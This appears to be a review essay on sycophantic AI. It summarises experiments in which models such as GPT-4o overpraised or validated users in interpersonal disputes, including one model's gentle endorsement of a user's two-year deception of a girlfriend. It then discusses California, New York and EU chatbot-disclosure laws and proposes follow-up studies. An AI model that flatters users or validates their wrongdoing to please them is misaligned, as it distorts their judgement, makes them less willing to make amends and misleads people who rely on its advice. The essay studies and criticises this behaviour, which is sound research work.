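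Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. Many people treat it as a neutral outsider, so the researchers compared it with people who had no stake in the dispute. They got similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. They accept that nobody knows how models would compare with friends and relatives. This disagreement over the right comparison affects the claim that models flatter more than people do, but not the experiments on influence, which assigned advice to participants at random.

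These figures concern validation, but Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise. They used a contribution's quality and the user's expected ability to estimate how much praise it deserved, and counted any praise in the reply beyond that amount as excess.

Excess praise was much more common when a question had no definite answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised users in 1.3 per cent of its replies on economics problems and 41.9 per cent of those on moral reasoning, compared with 53.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 on moral reasoning. The automatic measure may overstate the problem for Claude, because human judges found excess praise in only 29.6 per cent of the moral-reasoning replies they checked.

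The models overpraised people mainly because they gave similar amounts of praise whatever the user had written. When Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into tenths by how much praise the user deserved, the average amount deserved rose almost 200-fold from the lowest tenth to the highest, but the amount GPT-5.4 gave rose only about fourfold. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message roughly doubled GPT-5.4's rate of excess praise, from 7.1 to 15.2 per cent, although the work was no better. Both studies predate the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so current rates may differ.

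### The same advice from a person or an AI

In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues asked 801 people in the United States to imagine they had written one of four posts from the Reddit forum, about matters such as a quarrel with relatives or tension over household chores. Readers had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side.

Participants then read either GPT-4o's original reply defending the writer or a critical version. GPT-4o had also written the critical version, using the Reddit readers' arguments in the style of its first reply. The researchers told some participants in each group that another person had written the reply and told the rest that an AI had.

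After writing a message to the other person in the dispute, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends by apologizing, doing something to improve matters or changing their behaviour. They then rated the reply and its supposed author. The table shows the published estimates in scale points. The two trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

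| | Effect of approving instead of critical advice | Effect of AI label instead of human label |
|---|---|---|
| **The dispute** | | |
| Sense of being in the right | +1.55 | No detectable difference |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.04 | No detectable difference |
| **The reply and its author** | | |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | −0.64 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.96 | −0.67 |
| Trust in the author's competence | +0.68 | −0.56 |
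| Trust in the author's morality | +0.68 | −1.09 |

Approving advice raised participants' sense of being in the right by about 43 per cent and cut their willingness to make amends by about 21 per cent. Across the experiments with imagined disputes, about half the participants who read approving advice apologized or admitted fault in the messages they wrote, compared with three-quarters of those who read critical advice.

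The AI label clearly lowered people's trust in the adviser and their opinion of it, especially of its morality, but did not detectably change how they judged the dispute. An experiment that measured only trust or only judgement would have missed this difference.

Approval also offset some of the AI's disadvantage. If the two effects add together, people would have rated the quality of approving advice from an AI about a quarter of a point higher than that of critical advice from a person, and would have been slightly more likely to ask the AI again. Someone might therefore choose to consult a flattering AI over a critical person, even though people would still have trusted the AI's morality about 0.4 points less.

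### How much blunting could have gone unnoticed?

Here, blunting is the amount by which the AI label reduces the difference between approving and critical advice. The published figures allow a rough estimate of its margin of error, assuming that the four groups had about 200 people each and that the published effect of approval (1.55 points, with a margin of about 0.335 either way) is the effect under one of the two labels.

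The effect under each label has the same margin, so the margin on the difference between them is larger by a factor of √2:

**√2 × 0.335 ≈ 0.47**

Applied to Cheng and colleagues' similar experiment on tone, the same rule reproduces the margins they published, which supports the second assumption. The overall averages suggest that the effect of approval differed by only a few hundredths of a point between advice labeled as coming from a person and advice labeled as coming from an AI.

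| | Effect of approval | Estimated margin on blunting | Margin as a share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being in the right | 1.55 | 0.47 | 30% |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.04 | 0.46 | 44% |

The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the AI label removed most of the influence of approving advice. But the label could have removed nearly a third of the effect on people's sense of being right, or more than two-fifths of the effect on making amends. For the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction, the label would have had to cut the effect on feeling right by at least about 44 per cent, and the effect on making amends by at least about 63 per cent.

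An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, would have been more informative, as it was in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested AI labels on political chatbots.

Participants probably did not miss the label, because it clearly affected what they thought of the adviser. But as in many earlier experiments, doubts about the human label may have made the two labels seem more alike.

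Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also lacked neutral advice, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Approving advice was compared only with critical advice, so its effect looks larger than it would beside a reply that took no side. This matters less for comparing the labels, which made no detectable difference to people's judgement of the dispute after either kind of advice. It would be odd if they made a difference after neutral advice.

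A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured judgement and did not ask whether the approving reply made anyone feel proud, relieved or cared for. Someone could accept an AI's argument that they had behaved well and get no warmth from it. Rubin and colleagues found that people felt better when they thought a supportive reply came from a person, so the source of approval may affect people's feelings more than their judgement.

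Participants had also not done any of the things they read about. Someone who has just shouted at their sister may care more about who forgives them than someone imagining the quarrel would. The supposed human adviser was a stranger, and approval from a friend might have had more influence than approval from either the stranger or the AI. The research on how often models flatter also lacks a comparison with friends.

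### Why advice can persuade people who distrust its source

In some earlier experiments, people did make less use of what a machine told them. Recruits in Tong and colleagues' call centre study corrected fewer of their mistakes when they thought an AI had pointed them out. Players in Lee's trivia experiment became less willing to accept a computer's suggestions when it flattered them.

The kind of message may explain some of the difference. A trivia player who doesn't know the answer has to decide whether to trust the computer, while a reader of advice can consider the reasons given, and a good excuse is just as useful whoever thought of it. If this is right, an AI label should weaken approval that comes with reasons less than it weakens a bare compliment such as "You're a wonderful friend", which offers nothing to assess except the speaker's opinion. Cheng and colleagues did not test bare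 compliments.

Flattering advice can also influence people through what it leaves out. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the approving AI mentioned the other person in the dispute less often than the critical AI did, and it invited users to consider that person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its messages. A user who knows that an AI wrote the advice would still have to notice that this point of view is missing and supply it from memory.

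People may not notice that an AI is flattering them. According to a news report from Stanford (2026), where Cheng works, the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic-sounding language. For two years, one user had pretended to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

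This tone can make approval seem objective. In study 2b, approving advice had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective, leaving them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants in the live conversations often described the AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and did so about as often when it flattered them as when it criticized them.

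Perceived objectivity could also help explain why the label had no overall effect on judgement. Earlier research suggests that people tend to regard machines as more objective than humans. The AI label might therefore make the adviser seem less trustworthy but also less biased, and the effects of these two impressions on the advice's influence might roughly cancel out. By the same reasoning, a writer who thinks friends are too kind might be more encouraged by a chatbot's praise, mistakenly believing that a chatbot has no reason to be kind.

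The evidence for this explanation is limited, because participants rated the adviser's objectivity after reading the advice. People who found the reply convincing may have rated the adviser as objective for that reason. Researchers could test whether perceived objectivity increases the influence of flattery by telling some participants that the AI agrees with most users, then measuring whether its approval still persuades them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings of roughly this kind changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

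### A warmer tone and a real dispute

In study 2a, Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people the same four disputes, but everyone knew that the advice came from an AI. Some participants read the plain replies also used in study 2b, while others read the same content in the voice of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you".

Approving advice again had a large effect. It raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.07 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.34. The friendly tone did not detectably change either effect. If people gave more weight to approval from something that seemed to care about them, the friendly version should have been more persuasive. But a few warm phrases may not have made the AI seem any more capable of caring.

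Approving advice raised trust in the AI's morality by about 0.6 points when the AI sounded like a machine, but by almost nothing when it sounded like a friend. The evidence for this gap is weak because the margin of error nearly includes a difference of zero, but it suggests that a friendly tone can make people more suspicious of an AI that takes their side.

In Study 3, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their own lives instead of imagining one, such as a time they had excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable. Each person then discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and unacceptable.

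| Approving compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute (study 2a) | Real dispute (study 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Approval had a smaller effect on judgement when the dispute was real. People who remember an argument already have their own view of it, so they depend less on the reply than someone who has just read a short description. Outsiders had also clearly blamed the writer in the imagined disputes, whereas the researchers chose ambiguous situations for the live conversations. Still, a single conversation with what they knew was a machine moved people's view of their own conduct by about a point on a seven-point scale.

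Neither study 2a nor study 3 included a supposed human adviser, so they can't show whether approval from a person would have been more persuasive.

### When compliments give the flattery away

The suspicion of friendly approval in study 2a resembles the main result of *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026). Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot gave a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. For some users it then adopted that opinion, while for others it kept presenting both sides. Sun and Wang also varied whether it praised the user, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or stayed neutral and professional.

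Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, based on questions about whether it was artificial, insincere or only pretending in order to please.

| Authenticity (1–7) | Chatbot gave both sides | Chatbot adopted the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral manner | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Compliments | 4.03 | 3.55 |

The chatbot seemed most authentic when it agreed with users without praising them, and least authentic when it both agreed and praised. A chatbot that praised users but gave both sides was rated almost as authentic as the one that only agreed. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasant signal at face value but suspect a motive when they get several at once.

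Their participants' comments fit this account. One user of the complimentary, agreeable chatbot compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A user of the neutral, agreeable one also knew it was an AI and noticed that it kept agreeing, but didn't put this down to its programming, explaining, "I think I was making good points".

The numerical results are weaker evidence than the comments. The effect of praise differed by 0.86 points depending on whether the chatbot agreed with the user, with a margin of error of about 0.8. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference within either row of the table could be due to chance. The compliments were also hard to tell from ordinary politeness, since participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and encouragement and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang conclude that users trusted the complimentary chatbot less when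 it agreed with them, but they infer this from a statistical model in which authenticity affects trust.

Users' opinions of driverless cars did not change significantly overall. Opinions most often stayed firm or became stronger with the neutral, agreeable chatbot, at 73 per cent of users, compared with 57 per cent for the neutral one that gave both sides. Sun and Wang treat this comparison as exploratory, and with only about 56 people in each group, the gap is suggestive at best.

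An obvious compliment may therefore put people on guard. People who would reject "What a brilliant point!" from a chatbot may accept the same approval expressed as calm agreement. If so, users' complaints about gushing chatbots are a poor guide to how much flattery influences them, because users complain about the flattery they notice.

### Three weeks with a flattering AI

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one and asked people how they felt. The flattering version affirmed the user's views, while the neutral version presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both had the same instructions on tone.

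In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a flattering AI or a non-flattering one. The flattering AI was rated 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for "esteem support", which means validation and recognition of a person's strengths and is close to praise. In a separate survey, 228 people said they valued esteem support much more from someone close to them than from an AI. The flattering AI therefore seems to have provided a kind of support that people mainly wanted from other people.

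The longest experiment lasted three weeks and began with 1,364 people. Those assigned an AI talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships, careers and habits. After their conversations, users of the flattering AI said they felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one did. Study 2b did not collect such reports. The results show that affirmation can improve someone's mood more than an impartial reply when the person knows that either would come from a machine.

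The benefit did not wear off within three weeks. Users felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. Their mood after each session stayed level or declined slightly. Constant repetition might still make a machine's approval worthless over a longer period.

Flattery had little effect beyond the conversations. It did not make people rate themselves more highly compared with the average person, or feel more understood by other people. But users of the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for users of the neutral AI. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being easily understood by an AI makes human company seem worse by comparison. The difference is small, and they had planned the measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

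In a final experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which. Of these, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say that the AI they chose understood them and made conversation easy. People who preferred the challenging AI more often cited the objectivity of its advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants had called a flattering AI objective, but each had tried only one version. Trying several may help people recognize flattery, though many still prefer it.

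By the end of the three weeks, users of the flattering AI felt almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives, with an average gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral AI. The small gap doesn't show that an AI's approval affects people almost as much as a person's, because the AI responded attentively and agreed with users in every session, while their friends and relatives had sometimes been busy, tired or unconvinced. To compare the sources fairly, Ibrahim and colleagues would have needed to lead some participants to believe that the same flattering and neutral replies came from a human.

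## Laws that require chatbots to say they are not human

New York, California and the European Union now make companies tell some or all chatbot users that no human is replying. Such a notice can correct someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person. There is much less evidence that it makes people more careful about a chatbot's approval when they already know they are talking to one. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study knew that they were talking to an AI, and the flattering version still left them feeling better than the neutral one did.

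### What the laws require

New York has the simplest rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of a conversation, but need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

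The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. Adults get a notice that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. Users the operator knows are minors always get the notice. They also get a reminder, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft required the three-hour reminders for adults too. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed that requirement and weakened the bill in other ways, and some supporters withdrew their support.

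The European Union's *Art. 50 AI Act* requires companies to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise that one prominent notice is usually enough, but call for periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with children or with AI companions to which users may become attached.

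| | New York | California (SB 243) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive a notice | Every user of an AI companion | Known minors, and anyone else if a reasonable person would be misled | Anyone dealing directly with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| When | At the beginning, at most once a day | No set time | By the first interaction |
| Reminders | At least every three hours | At least every three hours, for known minors | No fixed interval, but the guidelines expect them in riskier settings |
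| Start date | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm the European date. SB 243 does not set a start date for its notices, so the table uses California's usual date for new laws, most of which take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which changes California's chatbot rules for children. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The law's text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) deletes SB 243's special rules for minors. From 1 July 2027, it instead requires operators to repeat the notice "periodically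 during extended interactions", in language suited to a child. If the deletion takes effect on the usual date, 1 January 2027, California will not require these reminders for the six months before the new rule begins.

The new law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. A child on the default settings would therefore never have reached a three-hour reminder.

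The European duty does not seem to cover a supervisor who forwards an AI's performance review, even without changing a word. The European Commission does not count it as direct interaction with an AI when a person passes on what the AI wrote. Employees in Marót and colleagues' experiment responded much worse to such a review than to one they thought the supervisor had written, so many would presumably want to know that an AI wrote it.

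### Deception and overtrust

A notice can correct a user's false belief that a chatbot is human. But a user who already knows it is a machine can still overtrust it, which means relying on it more than its accuracy or judgement warrants, and so take its approval too seriously. A notice helps that user only if being reminded that the chatbot is a machine leads them to rely on it less.

For adults, SB 243 addresses only deception, while New York's rule also covers users who know they are talking to an AI. The state lawmaker Alex Bores explained why in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He argued that people begin to treat a companion as human and respond to it emotionally even though they know it is an AI, and that a reminder interrupts this process before they become attached.

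The European Commission wants to reduce impersonation and fraud, but also to help people avoid "overreliance" and adjust how much they trust an AI. The exception for obvious cases fits the first aim better than the second, because someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot may still rely on it too much. The guidelines narrow the exception by making companies consider everyone likely to use a system, including children and elderly people, who may not realize as easily that it is an AI.

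Reeves and Nass's work gives Bores's argument some support. They thought people need to make an effort to override an automatic social response, and a reminder might prompt that effort. But people also learn to ignore notices they see often. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and advises companies to avoid it by fitting notices to the setting.

Three hours is also much longer than the conversations that have changed people's minds in experiments. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, eight rounds with an approving AI made people more certain that they had been in the right. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for twenty minutes every evening would see New York's opening notice each day but never the three-hour reminder.

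### Do AI labels reduce influence?

Gallegos and colleagues (2026, *PNAS Nexus*) found that AI labels did not make messages about public policy less persuasive. Cheng and colleagues found much the same for flattering advice. People trusted it less when it was labelled as AI, but the label made little difference to how much the advice changed their judgement of a dispute.

A reminder seems even less likely to reduce influence than these labels, because it tells chatbot users something they already know. Its one possible advantage is timing, since a notice that interrupts a conversation just after the chatbot has taken the user's side might make the user reconsider. By then, they may no longer be thinking about a label they read at the start.

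The results for policy messages also may not apply to praise. A label could weaken a bare compliment more than it weakens an argument, because a compliment gives the reader no reasons to assess. But people usually want a compliment to be true, and they may not look for reasons to doubt it.

Labels sometimes make people use advice less, as in Tong and colleagues' call-centre experiment. But that advice was accurate, so the label led people to trust it too little. A notice that lowers trust in everything an AI writes could stop people from trusting its flattery too much, but it could also make them ignore its useful corrections.

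### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued against routine reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, but they object to the assumption that regular reminders will protect people who deliberately seek out a chatbot to talk to. They think reminders may do little for these users and could harm some of them, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

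They start from the premise that such users already know what they are talking to. This is nearly true by definition, and there is fairly good evidence that knowledge alone provides little protection. Everyone in OpenAI's 28-day experiment knew they were using ChatGPT, yet those who discussed personal topics became more willing to confide in an AI. The regular users Volpato and colleagues followed also knew, and most described feeling better during or after a conversation.

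However, if doubt takes attention, as Lee's experiment with distracted players suggests, a reminder could work by drawing users' attention to a fact they know but have stopped thinking about. The evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that reminders will help much, but it doesn't show that they fail.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that a reminder could encourage people to reveal more. They are concerned that users may share intimate details without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or a lawyer (WUWM, 2026). In Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments, people were indeed less afraid of being judged when they thought an AI was supporting them.

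Experiments that recorded what people wrote suggest the opposite. In Shechtman and Horowitz's experiment, students made far fewer personal remarks, including disclosures, when they thought their partner was a program. Kleinert and colleagues' participants also wrote slightly less when told they were writing to an AI. Neither task gave people much to be ashamed of, so someone with an embarrassing secret may behave more as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect. The evidence on this step is mixed, and it comes from telling people the source at the outset, which may not have the same effect as reminding them later.

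The most serious claim is that reminders could deepen distress in people who are already isolated. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else may take "this is not a human" as a reminder that they are alone. Two findings support this indirectly. Rubin and colleagues' participants felt worse when they thought an AI had written a supportive reply, and Yin and colleagues' participants felt uneasy when they learned the source. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because neither team set out to study lonely people or reminded anyone repeatedly.

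These arguments partly conflict. If a reminder has no effect because users already know the source, it should not upset them or change what they disclose. Both arguments can hold only if a reminder affects feelings without affecting reliance, or affects only some users. The first possibility is worrying because, in the label experiments, an AI label reduced how supported people felt but did not detectably reduce the influence of flattering advice. A reminder with the same effects would make a chatbot somewhat less comforting without making users less likely to be misled by it.

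Laestadius and Campos-Castillo regard the effects of reminding users that a chatbot is not human as an open question. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to find out how these reminders affect emotional dependence on chatbots and what wording works best.

### Children and confused users

The case for notices is much stronger for people who don't know, or might forget, what they are talking to. Chatbots can now pass for people fairly easily. In a study of more than 1,200 people, Li and Shih excluded only 87 for not believing that GPT-4o was a human consultant. Many of Rubin and colleagues' participants preferred waiting for a person's reply to getting an AI's immediately. A user who mistakes an AI for a person can't make that choice, so an opening notice is worthwhile even if it never makes the AI's words less persuasive.

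Users can also become confused during a conversation. The European Commission expects chatbots to disclose what they are whenever a user asks or writes something that suggests confusion. This informs the people who need it without disturbing others, which avoids most of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objections. But the chatbot has to recognize the confusion, and a confused person may see no reason to ask.

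The case for repeated notices is stronger for children than for adults, and younger children tend to take praise at face value. A child who knows that a chatbot is a computer may still believe that it likes them.

A notice that says "I am not a human" does not correct that belief, and it would not have changed Richard Dawkins's mind about Claude. SB 1119 goes further for children by requiring operators, from July 2027, to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, or claiming to understand a child through a special relationship. If praise matters to children because they think someone means it, these limits may weaken its effect more than a notice that the chatbot is not human.

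Older teenagers are probably more like adults, since most of them know what a chatbot is. SB 243's reminder to take a break may be more useful to them than its reminder that the chatbot is not human, because the first suggests something to do.

### Warning people that a chatbot tends to agree

A notice such as "this is an AI" gives users no particular reason to doubt the chatbot's approval, and may even lead them to trust it more if they assume that a machine is more objective than a person. A notice such as "this system tends to agree with you" is about the approval itself.

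A simple calculation shows why this information should matter. Suppose that half of the people who describe a quarrel are in the right. A careful adviser sides with 90 per cent of them, and with 20 per cent of those in the wrong. A sycophantic adviser also sides with 90 per cent of the people in the right, but with 80 per cent of those in the wrong. The chance that someone is in the right, given that the adviser has approved of what they did, is:

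**Careful adviser: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%**

**Sycophantic adviser: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%**

These figures are invented, but in general a careful adviser's approval is good evidence that someone is in the right, while a sycophantic adviser's approval is almost none. Someone who hears the sycophant's approval and becomes 82 per cent sure of being in the right is overtrusting it by 29 percentage points. Knowing how often the adviser agrees with people who are in the wrong helps to prevent this mistake, but knowing that it is an AI doesn't, because either adviser could be one.

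Real users don't seem to make this correction when warned. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that such warnings changed people's opinion of the AI without reducing its effect on them.

In Fogg and Nass's 1997 experiment, compliments improved players' mood even though the players had been told the feedback was random. A warning that a chatbot "tends to" agree is far weaker and makes it easier to hope that a particular compliment is deserved.

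People may also not fully believe the warning, as seems to have happened with the students in Miura and Nittono's study. Others may accept that a chatbot flatters people in general but think they are an exception, as one user in Sun and Wang's study did.

Some people discount praise once they decide it is automatic, as students did in the follow-up to Lipnevich and Smith's experiment. Those students reached that conclusion themselves, without being warned. People may trust their own suspicions more than a standard warning, though this is only a guess. If so, showing users how a chatbot responds to the opposite opinion might work better than telling them that it tends to agree.

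California's SB 1119 will also require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with children. Operators that do not determine their users' ages must apply the same protections to everyone. This approach does not depend on children noticing, believing and acting on a warning.

The final wording is narrower than that of the June draft. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of that draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a rule against "excessively sycophantic" replies. The draft defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires to keep them engaged, and called it excessive if it was likely to impair their ability to make their own choices. A chatbot that calmly assured a teenager they were right to cut off a friend might have broken that rule.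 It would be less likely to break the final one, which mentions praise and flattery but not validation.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection based its concern partly on Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which studied approval of people's behaviour, not compliments. Models can express this approval in neutral language, so a company could remove gushing praise from its chatbot and keep much of the influence that worried the committee.

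The new rule will also be hard to apply, because someone has to decide how much praise a child's work deserves. Vennemeyer and colleagues measure excess praise automatically, but on questions of moral reasoning their method found it in Claude's replies more often than human judges did.

### How to test the notices

A good test would put notices into real conversations and vary the chatbot's replies at the same time. Each participant would describe a recent conflict from their own life to a chatbot that they knew was an AI. Some would talk to a version that took their side, and others to one that set out both sides. A few minutes in, participants would see one of these messages, or none:

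- "You are talking to an AI, not a person."
- "This system tends to agree with its users, even when they are wrong."
- "Consider taking a short break."

The suggestion of a break tests whether any interruption would make people think again. If it worked as well as the other messages, their content would not explain their effect.

Before and after the conversation, participants would rate how right they had been in the conflict. A panel of readers who did not know which chatbot anyone had used would also judge each conflict. The panel would have only the participant's side, but its judgments would still provide an outside standard for when approval was warranted.

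Participants whom the panel blamed would show overtrust if their confidence rose more after approving replies than after balanced ones. A useful notice would shrink that difference without changing the confidence of participants whom the panel supported. If the notice lowered everyone's confidence equally, it would only have made them distrust approval in general.

The experiment would need to be large. Four message conditions, including one with no message, and two kinds of reply make eight groups. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right after approving replies than after critical ones. If ratings varied as much as in study 2b, researchers would need about 340 people per group, or 2,700 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a notice halved an effect of that size. To detect a reduction of a quarter, they would need nearly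 11,000 in all. Comparing approving replies with balanced ones would probably produce a smaller effect and so require even more people. Analysing the people whom the panel blamed separately would also require more.

Researchers could use the same conversations to test Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concerns. They could count how many personal details people revealed after each message, and ask people how they felt and how lonely they were. They would have to recruit enough isolated people to analyse them separately, and have support ready for anyone who became distressed.

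To study praise, the researchers could replace the conflict with a short piece of writing and have teachers grade it without showing participants the grades. The chatbot would give everyone the same facts about their work, with or without compliments, and participants would report their mood and guess their grade. Among people whose weak work was praised, a notice might lower the guesses but leave the compliments just as pleasant, or it might make the compliments less pleasant without lowering the guesses. Repeating the sessions over several weeks would show whether people stopped paying attention to the notice before they stopped enjoying the praise.
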